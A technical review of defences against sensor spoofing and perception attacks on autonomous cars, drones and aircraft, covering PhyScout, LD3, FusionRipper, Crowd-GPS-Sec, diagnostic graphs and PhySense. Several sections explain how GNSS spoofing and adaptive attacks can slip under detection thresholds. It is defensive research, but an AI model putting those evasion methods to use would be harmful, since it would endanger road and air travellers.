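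The researchers ran each manipulation in five scenarios and used the results to set alarm thresholds that covered every manipulated case. This made a perfect result on those scenarios likely, and new scenarios would have been a stricter test.

The researchers also drove a small indoor vehicle at 1 metre per second towards ordinary and altered stop signs from three angles. PhyScout detected all the altered signs and raised no false alarms on the ordinary ones. The paper gives the number of trials as 20 in one place and 10 in another, and either is too few to establish a low false-positive rate.

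The rules for hidden and misclassified objects work only if the software first recognizes the object correctly. If it never detects the object, nothing disappears from the list and no label changes. Both networks missed the altered cone in every frame of Cao and colleagues' simulation, so the cone would probably not trigger either rule.

Xu and colleagues considered adaptive attackers, but mainly those who wanted to disturb the error score. In one frame, an attacker had to move more than 62% of the distinctive points to disturb the score. Small patches placed at random hardly changed it. These results suggest that false alarms would be difficult to cause. They are weaker evidence about whether an attacker could avoid detection, because hiding an obstacle might require disturbing only the points on that obstacle, which are far fewer.

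A slower false drift might also go undetected. The simulated test moved the reported position sideways by 0.2 units (presumably metres) per frame. At a distance of 20 metres, that shift moves a point by 7 pixels, while a shift of 0.02 metres moves it by only 0.7 pixels, which ordinary matching errors could hide. At ten frames per second, the smaller shift would still add up to a metre in five seconds. PhyScout compares recent frames but lacks the cumulative score that SAVIOR keeps, which could reveal a small, persistent error.

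### The visual-odometry check

Members of the same group adapted PhyScout for a wider range of robots in 2025. The new check, which Xu, Deng and Zhang describe in *Detecting Perception-based Attacks using Visual Odometry*, is based on visual odometry, a standard method of estimating a machine's motion from successive camera images.

The check combines a global test and a local test. The global test uses points from the whole image to detect false position or motion data, and runs only on frames in which the scene has changed enough. The local test runs on every frame and uses the points inside each object's rectangle to detect hidden or misclassified objects. It also needs the object's motion relative to the robot, which can come from LiDAR, a camera or radar.

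The researchers ran ten simulations of each manipulation in sunshine, on a rainy night and in fog, and compared the check with two others:

| Check | Detected outside fog | Detected in fog | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-odometry check | 99.5% of all four manipulations | 0% | 64 to 82 ms |
| PercepGuard | 99% of misclassifications | 0% | 435 ms |
| DetectorGuard, which looks for hidden objects | 74% of hidden objects | 0% | 119 ms |

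The 99.5% figure is hard to interpret because one miss in 200 runs would produce it, but the description implies well under 200 runs outside fog. The example graphs add little to the evidence for PhyScout, since the sideways-shift test starts at the same frame and reaches the same peak error of 132 in both papers.

All three checks failed in fog because the object-detection software worked poorly, and the visual-odometry check also had trouble finding distinctive points. Detected objects flickered in and out, which caused false alarms. This is a general problem with the hidden-object rule, because an untampered detector that briefly misses a car produces the same pattern as an attacker who hides it.

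The visual-odometry check also raised false alarms on highways. At higher speeds, fewer points stayed in view long enough for the system to locate them reliably, so it matched some incorrectly. Xu and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate for these conditions. This is a serious gap because fast driving leaves the least time to recover from an attack or an unnecessary response.

### How much each check relies on honest telemetry

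The checks depend on different parts of the vehicle's data:

| Check | What it tests | What has to be honest |
|---|---|---|
| SAVIOR | Position, inertial and line-following data | The software that runs the check, and at least one sensor or command that reveals the conflict |
| PercepGuard | The class of a detected object | The vehicle's speed, for the extended version |
| PhyScout | Position, motion and detected objects | The camera images, and the commands used to predict motion |
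| Visual-odometry check | Position, motion and detected objects | Most of the camera image, and the object's relative motion in the local test |

Only the PercepGuard experiments test an attacker who also controls the telemetry. When the attacker falsified only the camera data, the extended version detected 99% of adaptive attacks. Adding false LiDAR data reduced this only to 98%, probably because the changing size of an object's rectangle already reveals its relative speed. Adding false speed-sensor data instead reduced detection to 85%, and adding both reduced it to 73%.

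The 85% is close to the 86% that the basic version achieved without speed data. The tests used different datasets, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that speed data lose most of their value once an attacker controls them. Man and colleagues note that earlier attacks on speed sensors required equipment within a few centimetres of the vehicle. That makes a roadside attack unlikely, but someone could still tamper with a parked car.

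Wheelspin on ice can cause a similar conflict without an attacker, because the scenery seems to move too slowly for the reported speed. Comparing wheel speed with accelerometer and gyroscope readings can help distinguish wheelspin from false images.

An intruder in the vehicle's software is a harder problem, which PercepGuard and PhyScout exclude. Quinonez and colleagues allow for malicious software that inserts false sensor data, but they assume the check runs in a protected part of the system that the intruder can't alter. If other components might be compromised, they say, the check should read each sensor directly and be the only software allowed to send commands to the motors. In their drone, however, the check received sensor data through the same messaging system as the other software. An intruder who could rewrite both the camera images and the motion data in that system could make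 them match.

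## Satellite position checked against lanes, inertial sensors and other receivers

An automated car can detect every object around it and still leave the road if it is wrong about its own position. Satellite positioning is vulnerable because most civilian signals carry no proof of who sent them. The car's LiDAR, camera and inertial sensors can expose a false position, as can radio receivers elsewhere.

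### How a Kalman filter weights its sources

A driverless car needs a position accurate to centimetres to stay in its lane. Most designs combine three sources. A satellite receiver reports a position, inertial sensors measure how the car has moved since then, and a LiDAR locator matches the current point cloud to a detailed map. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen and colleagues surveyed 18 conference papers on such combinations and found that 14 used a Kalman filter.

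The filter stores a position estimate x and a variance P, which expresses how uncertain the estimate is. It repeats two steps. In the prediction step, it uses the inertial readings to move the estimate forward, and P grows because inertial errors accumulate. In the update step, it takes a position reading z from the satellite receiver or the LiDAR locator, along with the variance R that the source states for it:

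K = P / (P + R)

new estimate = x + K · (z − x)

new variance = (1 − K) · P

The weight K lies between 0 and 1, and is high when the filter's estimate is uncertain and the new reading's reported error is small. These formulas cover only one direction, while a real filter uses matrices to update position, speed and orientation together.

Most filters test for outliers before the update. They reject or limit a reading if (z − x)² / (P + R) exceeds about 3.84, which should happen to only 5% of readings if the stated variances are right.

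Suppose the satellite receiver states a standard error of 0.3 metres. The effect of a false sideways reading then depends heavily on how uncertain the filter already is:

| | Filter confident | Filter uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Filter's standard error | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| Weight K of the satellite reading | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Largest false offset that passes the outlier test | 0.62 m | 0.83 m |
| Resulting shift in the estimate | 0.06 m | 0.42 m |

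When the filter's uncertainty is high, it accepts larger errors and gives them more weight, so one false reading can move the estimate nearly seven times as far as when its uncertainty is low.

The other sources can correct a position estimate that false satellite readings have shifted. In Apollo, the satellite position arrives once a second and the LiDAR position five times a second. When the LiDAR position has low estimated uncertainty, it can therefore correct the estimate up to five times for each false satellite reading.

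### FusionRipper and the rejection of accurate data

Shen and colleagues examined Apollo's localization software, which has a published accuracy of 5.4 centimetres. They searched for the largest sideways error that false satellite positions could cause within ten seconds. In artificial data without sensor noise, this error never exceeded 8 centimetres. In a recording of a real drive, it stayed under half a metre in 71% of the ten-second periods but exceeded 2 metres in 14%.

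In the periods with the largest errors, the error grew exponentially. Suppose false readings have already moved the estimate 1.2 metres sideways, and the filter and the LiDAR locator each have a standard error of 0.3 metres. An accurate LiDAR reading then scores 1.2² / (0.3² + 0.3²) = 8 on the outlier test, so the filter rejects it, leaving the false satellite position as the only one that still influences the estimate. Shen and colleagues call this the take-over effect.

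It occurred mainly when the filter was already uncertain and the LiDAR locator was matching the map poorly. Ordinary noise and matching errors cause such periods. An attacker can't predict them or create them at will, but can exploit them when they occur.

FusionRipper is an attack designed to do this. Shen and colleagues tested it on six recordings of real drives, counting an attempt as successful if the position error became large enough to put the car off the road or into the oncoming lane. An error of about 0.9 metres is enough to leave a narrow local road. Given two minutes, FusionRipper succeeded in at least 97% of attempts to put the car off the road and at least 91% of attempts to put it into the oncoming lane. Random false positions, tested on one of the recordings, succeeded in 3.7% and 0.2% of attempts, respectively.

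The 97% and 91% figures use the best settings for each recording, which an attacker would not know in advance. With settings chosen beforehand, the average success rates were 84% and 81%. Shen and colleagues altered recorded data rather than attacking a real car. For five recordings they lacked a suitable map, so they assumed LiDAR positioning was always right, which should have made the manipulation harder.

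### LD3 compares the position with the lane markings

A car with a false position estimate steers in the opposite direction to the error. If the estimate is half a metre too far to the right, the car corrects to the left and ends up half a metre left of the lane's centre. The lane markings in the camera image then show the error directly.

Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, proposed a check called LD3, which compares the car's estimated position with the lane markings it detects. Many driver-assistance systems already detect these markings to keep a car centred, but driverless cars generally don't use them for localization because they show where the car is within a lane, not on the map. The researchers also found that LiDAR locators depend very little on the markings, so lane detection may still work well when the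 locator performs poorly.

LD3 works as follows:

1. It looks up the fused position on the map and calculates the car's sideways distance from the lane's centre.
2. A neural network finds the lane lines in the camera image, and LD3 calculates the same distance from them. If one line is missing or wrong, it uses the lane width from the map to compensate.
3. It feeds the difference between the two distances into a cumulative-sum test like SAVIOR's, with an allowance of 0.6 metres and a threshold of 0.1 metres.
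4. If the score exceeds the threshold, the car stops in its lane.

With these settings, LD3 raises an alarm as soon as a single difference exceeds 0.7 metres. It checks the fused position instead of the raw satellite position because the raw position is much noisier in normal driving.

The researchers applied FusionRipper at 562 starting points in four recordings of real drives. LD3 detected every attack and raised no false alarms. On a separate night-time drive of about 25 kilometres, it detected all 98 simulated attacks and raised no alarms on the 98 unaltered road segments.

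These results are less conclusive than they look. The researchers chose the allowance and threshold on the same four recordings, where the difference in normal driving never reached 0.6 metres. The night drive produced no false alarms in 98 segments, but the actual false-alarm rate could still be about 3% per segment.

Testing on recordings may also make detection look earlier than it would be on the road. Recorded data can't respond to steering, so the researchers added the error to the position estimate and the opposite error to the camera's measurement. This doubles the difference between them, which explains how LD3 could detect an error of only 0.36 metres in one example. In a real car that steered quickly enough to compensate for the error as it grew, the position estimate would stay near the lane centre and only the camera's measurement would change. The error might then have to approach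 0.7 metres before LD3 raised an alarm.

SAVIOR did only slightly better than guessing on the same recordings. On a route with many turns, its simplified steering model was off by an average of 1.08 metres after one second. An error under half a metre can take a car out of a narrow lane, so a check that works on a drone with 50 metres of space around it may be useless on a road.

### Stopping without a reliable position

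A car can't stop in its lane if it keeps steering by the false position. Braking from 27 metres per second at 4 metres per second squared takes about 7 seconds and 93 metres. When the researchers let the car brake while still using the false estimate, more than 75% of the attacks on one highway recording succeeded, even though LD3 had detected them.

During the stop, LD3 therefore uses a Kalman filter to combine the position estimate with the camera's measurement, giving less weight to whichever has recently shown the larger distance from the lane's centre. To set the weights, it adds up each source's recent distances and divides each total by the geometric mean of the two totals, which gives the source's uncertainty score. For example, totals of 4 metres and 1 metre have a geometric mean of 2 metres, so the scores are 2 and 0.5. The full calculation also includes the uncertainty that each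 source reports.

With this method, every car in the recorded tests stopped within its lane, although four on the highway briefly crossed a line. In a simulator where the car did respond to steering, Shen and colleagues ran LD3 with Apollo ten times in each of four scenarios. LD3 detected every attack and stopped the car in its lane. Without LD3, the car left the road or hit something in all four scenarios.

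The researchers also tested a full-sized experimental vehicle in a car park at 2 and 4 metres per second. With LD3, it stopped within 10 centimetres of the lane's centre, while without LD3 it strayed more than 2 metres before they stopped it by remote control. But they took the lane lines from the map and the vehicle's true position, because its camera software could not measure the lines in metres. The test therefore supports the stopping method but doesn't show how well the camera check works on a real car.

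The weighting rule suits an error that grows faster than the steering can follow, and the tests included only fast attacks. A slower error could leave the false estimate near the lane's centre and the accurate camera measurement farther away, and the rule would then penalize the camera.

### Where lane markings do not help

LD3 switches off where the map shows no lane markings, such as at junctions. The researchers examined 1,813 attack attempts, and only 15 (0.8%) reached their goal in such places. They conclude that LD3 can cover the other 99.2%. That figure is an upper limit on coverage, not a measured detection rate, and it assumes that the attacker can't choose where the position error becomes large.

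Checking position against lane markings also cannot detect an error along the road, which could make the car's estimated arrival at a junction too early or too late. A sideways error of exactly one lane's width would still make the car appear centred in a lane, so LD3 has to detect the error before it grows that large.

An adaptive attacker could keep the error just below the alarm level. The researchers calculate that, if the camera's measurement is exact, this error could reach at most 0.7 metres, just enough for the car to touch the lane line. Exploiting unusually large camera errors would raise the limit to between 1.06 and 1.29 metres. They consider this acceptable because it is below the 1.3 metres needed to leave the local roads in their recordings, but it exceeds the 0.9 metres that the FusionRipper study gave for narrower roads.

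LD3 is also not designed to handle simultaneous attacks on the position and the camera. When the researchers tested false lane markings alone, the weighting rule kept the car within about 10 centimetres of the centre on average, because the false markings indicated the larger deviation.

### Comparing the signals with movement and local networks

Other checks look for conflicts in the signals that the satellite receiver measures. A receiver can measure the phase of a satellite's radio wave, which has a wavelength of about 19 centimetres. If the antenna moves 5 centimetres straight towards one satellite, the phase of that satellite's signal changes by about a quarter of a cycle, while the phase of a signal arriving at right angles to the movement hardly changes. False signals from a single transmitter all arrive from the same direction, so their phases change together.

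In *GNSS spoofing detection using carrier phase and consumer INS*, Spanghero, Johansson and Papadimitratos (2025) measured the antenna's movement with cheap inertial sensors like those in phones. Their detector was up to 90% accurate in laboratory and field tests. Phones were harder to protect because their software did not supply the carrier phase data the method needs.

A phone or car can also compare its satellite position with the Wi-Fi networks and mobile-phone masts around it. Oligeri, Sciancalepore and colleagues (2022), in *GPS spoofing detection via crowd-sourced information for connected vehicles*, collected data over 196 kilometres of driving. Wi-Fi data could expose a false position in about 6 seconds and mobile-network data in about 30. A car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 180 metres in the first case and 900 in the second, so such a check would suit a delivery log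 or a navigation app better than lane keeping.

Two 2025 papers detect attacks by combining satellite, onboard and network data. *GNSS Spoofing Detection Based on Opportunistic Position Information*, by Liu and Papadimitratos, reports up to three times the true-positive rate of earlier methods at a low false-positive rate. *Guardian Positioning System (GPS) for Location Based Services* reports detecting attacks within 5 seconds, but warns that attackers can falsify the satellite position and other positioning methods together.

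### One false signal, many receivers

A satellite receiver calculates its position from differences between the arrival times of several signals. If one transmitter sends a complete set of false signals, they all reach a given receiver with the same delay, so the differences don't depend on where the receiver is. Every receiver in range then calculates nearly the same false position. *LSTM-based GNSS Spoofing Detection Using Low-cost Spectrum Sensors* (Calvo-Palomino, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2020) reports that in June 2017 more than 20 ships in the Black Sea gave an identical position, about 25 nautical miles (46 kilometres) from where they were.

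Two receivers at opposite ends of a ship should report positions a ship's length apart, so a different spacing suggests spoofing. In *Multi-receiver GPS Spoofing Detection* (2016), Jansen, Tippenhauer and Pöpper turned this comparison from a theoretical idea into a working system. The comparison could fail if an attacker gives each receiver its own false position and preserves the spacing.

*Crowd-GPS-Sec* (Jansen, Schäfer and colleagues, 2018) applies a similar idea to aircraft. Most airliners regularly broadcast their identity, position and speed over a system called ADS-B, and the OpenSky Network collects these messages from ground stations, many of them run by volunteers. Crowd-GPS-Sec checks the reported positions and the messages' arrival times for contradictions. For example, several aircraft affected by one spoofing transmitter may report almost the same position although their messages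 clearly come from different places. The reports can also help locate the transmitter, as Jansen, Pöpper and Schmitt had proposed in an earlier poster. The system needs no new monitoring stations and no changes to the aircraft's receivers (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, 2018).

### What arrival times reveal

Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If an aircraft reports a position 60 kilometres from station A and 63 kilometres from station B, its message should reach B 10 microseconds after it reaches A. A gap of only 6 microseconds would put the sender 1.8 kilometres farther from B than from A, so either the reported position is wrong or one of the stations is at fault.

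The same comparison can expose two deceptions. A false satellite signal can make a real aircraft miscalculate its position and broadcast the wrong one, or someone on the ground can broadcast messages that appear to come from an aircraft that doesn't exist.

Volunteers' stations don't share an exact clock, which makes it harder to compare when a signal reaches each one. In *Scaling the Timing-Based Detection of Anomalies in Real-World Aircraft Trajectories*, Baege, Schaller and colleagues (2024) avoid this problem by looking at how the error changes during a flight. The error is the difference between the measured gap in arrival times at two stations and the gap expected from the aircraft's reported position. If one station's clock is always 40 microseconds ahead, it shifts every measured gap by the same 40 microseconds, so the error stays constant. If a fixed transmitter imitates a moving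 aircraft, the measured gap stays constant while the expected gap changes, so the error varies.

Their method calculates the variance of this error for each flight and each pair of stations. It excludes any station whose median variance is too high, then flags a flight if the median variance across its remaining station pairs exceeds a limit. It uses medians because anyone can register a station, including a dishonest one, and a few bad stations can't change the result as long as they appear in fewer than half of the pairs.

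Some false flights pass the check. If an aircraft flies directly towards two stations that lie one behind the other, the difference between its distances to them stays the same. The difference also stays the same for a fixed transmitter, so one can imitate such a flight. Measurements from a third station off to one side would distinguish the two.

### Eight months of OpenSky data

Baege and colleagues applied the method to air traffic over central Europe from July 2022 to February 2023, using more than 2 billion records a day. They found no clear evidence of widespread deliberate manipulation. Most of the conflicts they could explain came from faulty equipment.

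Some stations had imprecise clocks, and others reported their own locations incorrectly. One aircraft broadcast inaccurate positions for long periods over a wide area, which suggests a defect, since an attacker on the ground would affect many aircraft in one region. In another case, two aircraft used the same identification code, and the software mixed up their positions. The researchers couldn't explain a few brief episodes in which an aircraft's reported position almost stopped moving, and didn't rule out false satellite signals.

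They then altered some of the recorded flights to simulate the two deceptions:

| Simulated manipulation | Altered flights | Detected | Unaltered flights flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed transmitter imitates an aircraft | 1,763 | 81% | 154 (0.08%) |
| False satellite signal diverts an aircraft by 20 degrees | 1,072 | 48% | 14 (0.01%) |

The gap in detection between fixed transmitters and diverted aircraft is wider than the table shows, because the diversion test included only flights with more than 1,000 position messages, and on flights that long the method detected 97% of the fixed transmitters. A diverted aircraft is harder to detect because its true path separates gradually from the reported one. The resulting error also looks much like the error from a station with the wrong location.

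The 154 flagged flights came from 216 hours of data, or about one every 84 minutes. Some had real equipment faults, so an operator might not regard them all as false alarms. The software takes about five minutes to process an hour of traffic, so it could run continuously. But a crew would benefit only if someone on the ground passed on the warning.

### What crews fell back on in 2025 and 2026

An airliner's flight management system normally combines satellite and inertial positions. If the satellite signal disappears, the system continues from the last known position using inertial data, according to the international federation of pilots' associations (IFALPA, 2025). Within range of ground beacons, it can also use VOR for direction and DME for distance.

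That sequence works best when the signal disappears completely. A convincing false signal may keep influencing the combined position, and an IFALPA safety bulletin warns that erroneous data can "override more robust sensors". FusionRipper had the same effect on Apollo's filter, although aircraft systems are designed differently.

*Serious incident to the Airbus A319 registered YR-URS operated by Dan Air*, a preliminary notice from the French accident investigation agency (BEA) based on Romanian information, describes an incident near Bacău, Romania, on 2 December 2025. Both satellite receivers produced repeated fault messages during the descent. The aircraft still indicated high position accuracy, but it was about 4 nautical miles (7.4 kilometres) to the right of the localizer, the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline.

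While the crew tried to rejoin the beam, the terrain alarm sounded. They climbed to about 11,000 feet, asked air traffic control for directions to the runway and landed. The beam and the controllers provided evidence that did not come from the aircraft's own position estimate. The regional newspaper Deșteptarea reports that the airline's internal inquiry blamed false satellite signals, while Romania's safety authority opened a separate investigation.

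The terrain alarm was weaker evidence than it might seem. IATA, the airlines' trade association, notes that terrain warning systems and ADS-B broadcasts both depend on satellite positioning, so one false signal can corrupt the cockpit map, the alarm and the position the aircraft broadcasts. A 2024 workgroup report circulated by ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describes large numbers of false terrain alerts and says the warning system may not work properly even after the satellite signal returns. The preliminary notice doesn't say whether the alarm at Bacău was justified, but climbing was the safe response either way.

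Ground beacons can also give wrong information. On 19 August 2026, a French Bee Airbus A350 flying from Paris to La Réunion lost satellite positioning shortly after departure. Over the Red Sea it encountered jamming, which drowns out the real signal without replacing it. According to BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A350 registered F-HMIX operated by French Bee*, the crew then noticed errors in the distances from DME beacons during the descent. They made a visual approach and landed safely. The investigation is still in progress, and the notice does not establish whether the DME errors were connected with the jamming.

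According to an ICAO (2026) briefing, a receiver may appear to have recovered after a false signal ends but keep false satellite data and times in its memory, so that position errors return hours later. Only a complete restart reliably clears the false data. The briefing also lists the inertial reference system among the equipment that false signals can affect. If the false satellite position has already corrupted the inertial position, a crew comparing the two may find that they agree.

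Pilots' reports give only a partial count of such events. Pilots reported between 2.6% and 8.1% of detected interference events each month from December 2025 to May 2026, according to slides from an ICAO (2026) workshop.

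## Working out which source is wrong

A failed consistency check does not by itself show which source is wrong, and neither does fusion. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that fusion can mask a degraded sensor without identifying it. One way to find the faulty source is to run several checks and work out which faults would explain the whole pattern of passes and failures. Another is to look for the most physically plausible description of the scene.

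### Diagnostic graphs

Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, developed a general method for inferring faults from failed tests. They divide a perception system into modules, such as the software that detects objects in camera images, and outputs, such as the resulting list of objects. Each module and output has one or more failure modes, or specific ways it can go wrong. For example, a list of objects can omit a real object, include a false one, or give an object the wrong position or class.

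A diagnostic test compares two outputs or checks a single output against a requirement. Liu and Park's comparison of camera and LiDAR detections could be one such test. A diagnostic graph connects each test to the failure modes it covers and includes prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong.

The meaning of a test result depends on how reliable the test is. An ideal test fails whenever at least one of the failure modes it checks for is present. A more realistic test that compares two outputs may pass when both are wrong in the same way. The weakest kind of test that Antonante and colleagues consider never raises a false alarm but can miss any fault.

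A probabilistic test can miss a real fault or react when there is none. Suppose a test has a 90% chance of reacting to a camera fault and a 2% chance of reacting to a LiDAR that works properly. If only the camera is faulty, the test passes with probability 0.10 × 0.98, or about 10%.

Antonante and colleagues tried three ways of inferring the faults from the test results:

1. Deterministic inference finds the smallest set of failure modes that explains the results.
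2. Probabilistic inference uses a factor graph, a model that multiplies the probability of each test result by the prior probability of the faults. It looks for the most probable set of faults.
3. Learned inference trains a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of the graph, on examples with known faults.

Deterministic inference ranks explanations only by their number of faults, so one rare fault ranks above two common ones, even when the two common faults together are more likely. Probabilistic inference can avoid this error if its probabilities are accurate.

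### How well it worked on Apollo

The researchers applied these methods to Apollo in a driving simulator. They monitored four modules: the camera, LiDAR and radar detectors, and the fusion software. They used three tests for each of the six pairs of outputs, and the 18 tests covered 16 failure modes.

They also tried two simple rules. One marks every source involved in a failed test as wrong. The other marks whichever source ranks lower in a fixed order of reliability: radar, fusion, LiDAR, camera. The table gives the share of failure modes that each method correctly identified as present or absent.

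| Method | All failure modes | Outputs | Modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Fixed order of reliability | 92.4% | 94.7% | 85.6% |
| Smallest set of faults | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% |
| Blame every source in a failed test | 84.9% | 89.1% | 72.1% |

The factor graph's overall accuracy is 93.3%, which with 16 failure modes means about one wrong judgement each time the monitor runs. The paper's text gives the overall accuracy as 96.72%, but that is the figure for outputs.

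These scores look high partly because most failure modes were absent most of the time. The factor graph found only 67% of the failures that occurred, and 85% of the failures it reported were real. Those two figures are consistent with the outputs column if about 146 of the 1,980 output failure modes in the test set were present. In that case, a monitor that never reported a failure would have scored about 93% on outputs, almost as high as the score for the search for the smallest set of faults.

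The factor graph was worse at the simpler task of detecting that something was wrong. It was 77% accurate, compared with 89% for a rule that raises an alarm whenever any test fails, because the factor graph sometimes classifies a failed test as a false alarm. A designer could use the rule to raise the alarm and the factor graph to look for the cause.

The main dataset is also small, with 1,650 samples taken 0.3 seconds apart, or about eight minutes of simulated driving. The faults were ordinary perception errors in difficult scenes, such as an overturned truck in the lane, not deliberate manipulation.

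In a separate simulation, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it but the camera did not, and the factor graph correctly identified the camera as faulty 7.2 seconds before the collision, when the car needed 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's. The camera and LiDAR both missed it, so every test passed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again. Antonante and colleagues suggest a test that accounts for objects being unlikely to vanish when they leave a sensor's view.

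### Why identifying t faults takes 2t + 1 units

The theory behind these graphs comes from work on computers that test one another. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1967), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, divided a system into units, each of which tests some of the others. According to Ahlswede and Aydinian, in *On diagnosability of large multiprocessor networks*, the model assumes that a working unit always correctly judges the units it tests, while a faulty unit can give any result.

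If up to t units may be faulty, identifying all of them from one set of results requires at least 2t + 1 units. Each unit also needs at least t others to test it.

Four units are too few to identify two faults. Suppose A and B pass each other, C and D pass each other, and each pair fails the other. Either pair could be faulty. Adding a fifth unit, E, makes it possible to tell which. If E fails A and B and passes C and D, then A and B are the faulty pair, because otherwise C, D and E would all be faulty, which is more than two faults.

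The two conditions are necessary but not always sufficient. In *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems*, Hakimi and Amin (1974) proved that the conditions are sufficient if no two units test each other, and worked out the conditions for the general case.

Comparing a camera with a LiDAR shows only whether they match, not which one is wrong. Antonante and colleagues therefore adapted the theory to comparisons that always fail when exactly one side is wrong but may pass or fail when both are. The minimum is still three sources to identify one fault and five to identify two, provided there are enough comparisons.

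The guarantee depends on the quality of the tests. With ideal tests, up to five simultaneous failure modes can be identified in the Apollo graph. The limit drops to three if comparisons may miss an error that the compared outputs share, and to zero if tests may miss any fault. The researchers made this last assumption for deterministic inference in their experiment, so the results of that method had no guarantee.

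The number of wrong sources is t, even if they share a cause. An intruder who alters both the LiDAR and the radar data creates two faults, so a system with three sensors is no longer guaranteed to identify them.

### A camera against a LiDAR and a radar

Suppose the LiDAR and radar both detect a stationary car 30 metres ahead, but the camera detects nothing there. The camera conflicts with both other sensors, which agree with each other.

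| What is wrong | Camera and LiDAR | Camera and radar | LiDAR and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | Conflict | Conflict | Agree |
| LiDAR only | Conflict | Agree | Conflict |
| Radar only | Agree | Conflict | Conflict |
| LiDAR and radar, different errors | Conflict | Conflict | Conflict |
| LiDAR and radar, same error | Conflict | Conflict | Agree |

The LiDAR and radar may agree with each other while the camera disagrees with both. If at most one sensor can be wrong, the camera must be the one. If two can be wrong, a common error in the LiDAR and radar produces the same pattern. Repeating the three comparisons doesn't distinguish these explanations if the errors persist.

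The relative likelihood of a camera fault depends on which causes of failure the LiDAR and radar share. Suppose each sensor is wrong in 1% of such situations. If the LiDAR and radar fail independently, and their errors match one time in ten when both are wrong, the probability of a matching double error is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1 in 100,000. A camera fault is then 1,000 times as likely.

Now suppose that both streams pass through one computer, and that in 0.2% of such situations a fault there adds the same false car to both. A camera fault is then only about five times as likely as this shared fault, so the probability that the camera is at fault falls from 99.9% to about 83%. These rates are invented and apply to accidental faults. During an attack, the odds depend on which sources the attacker can reach.

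More evidence can separate the two explanations if it doesn't depend on the component under suspicion:

| Additional evidence | If the camera is wrong | If the LiDAR and radar share an error |
|---|---|---|
| Lane markings in the image | The car hides some of them, or the image is too poor to show them | They are visible where the car should hide them |
| A second camera with different detection software | It detects the car | It detects nothing there |
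| LiDAR and radar data read directly from the sensors | The car is still there | The car is missing, if the shared computer added it |
| Traffic ahead | Other vehicles avoid the spot | Other vehicles drive through it |

No single check is conclusive. A second camera may also miss a car in thick fog. Reading the sensors directly won't help if the false signals reached them from outside. A report from another vehicle could add a different viewpoint, but the sender may be dishonest.

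The surroundings can cause a failed test even if no component is broken. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) includes the environment in its causal model of test results. Darkness, for example, can cause visual feature tracking to fail, so a failed visual test is weaker evidence of a camera fault if the scene is known to be dark.

Several alarms may have one cause. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes tests on automated shuttles in which the researchers made subsystems fail. A sensor failure triggered errors even in modules not directly connected to the sensor. The framework uses a map of the dependencies between modules to ignore these secondary errors, so that three alarms caused by one LiDAR do not count as three independent pieces of evidence.

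### PhySense compares a label with the rest of the scene

PhySense, by Yu and colleagues, addresses a narrower problem. It assumes that the camera records the scene accurately but that a patch or projected pattern makes the recognition software misclassify an object. The source of the error is therefore known in advance, and the task is to detect the wrong label and find the right one.

PhySense first estimates each object's 3D position and size from the camera images. It then gathers evidence about the object's class in three ways:

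- Appearance: It compares the object's size with the sizes typical of each class, and a trained classifier judges the texture of eight small regions of its surface.
- Motion: A neural network classifies the object's behaviour, such as turning left, from its changing position, speed and acceleration. Physical rules exclude impossible answers.
- Relations: Rules identify interactions between objects, such as one vehicle following another or giving way to a cyclist.

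A conditional random field combines the evidence. This is a statistical model that scores complete sets of labels for related items instead of labelling each item separately. Here the objects are the nodes of a graph, and their interactions are the links between them. The total score has the form

score = sum of appearance and motion terms for each object + sum of relation terms for each linked pair

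PhySense searches for the set of labels with the highest score. Training sets the weights of the motion and relation terms for each class, because some evidence is more useful for some classes than for others.

Suppose a patch makes the software label a car as a person. In a simplified example with invented scores, the evidence might be:

| Evidence | Score for "car" | Score for "person" |
|---|---|---|
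| Size | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Texture, partly covered by the patch | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Motion | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Another car follows it | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total | 2.65 | 0.66 |

The patch makes the texture look slightly more like a person, but the other evidence outweighs it. PhySense raises an alarm because its label differs from the original, and it suggests "car" as the correction. PhySense adds the scores together, so one corrupted feature usually can't decide the result. For the same reason, strong evidence from size alone can't rule out a label that everything else supports.

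To save time, PhySense also carries labels forward from earlier frames if they agreed with the recognition software.

### What PhySense achieved

Yu and colleagues tested PhySense on objects that the recognition software had classified correctly until they added a digital patch or simulated projection. These are the results for the larger patches:

| Data | Misclassified objects | Flagged | Correct class restored | False-positive rate |
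|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 15,810 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| KITTI | 3,737 | 100% | 99.99% | 0% |
| Carla simulator | 13,089 | 99.9% | 98.9% | 5.1% |

Smaller patches gave similar results. Most errors were confusions between cars and trucks, which would often make little difference to how the vehicle should drive. The paper also reports a 5.4% false-negative rate for nuScenes, where a false negative is an object that both the recognition software and PhySense labelled wrongly. With 98.3% of labels corrected, that rate should be about 1.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

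PercepGuard flagged 95.9% of misclassified objects in the same attacks, but its false-positive rate was 23%, compared with the 5% that Man and colleagues had reported. Yu and colleagues found that the attacks also disturbed the rectangles around objects and left gaps in the objects' tracks. An object then seemed to jump between positions, so PercepGuard sometimes mistook a cyclist for a faster vehicle.

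To find out how much each kind of evidence mattered, the researchers removed one at a time and retrained the system:

| Evidence removed | Correct class restored |
|---|---|
| None | 98.3% |
| Relations | 88.6% |
| Texture | 87.0% |
| Motion | 83.3% |
| Size | 70.2% |

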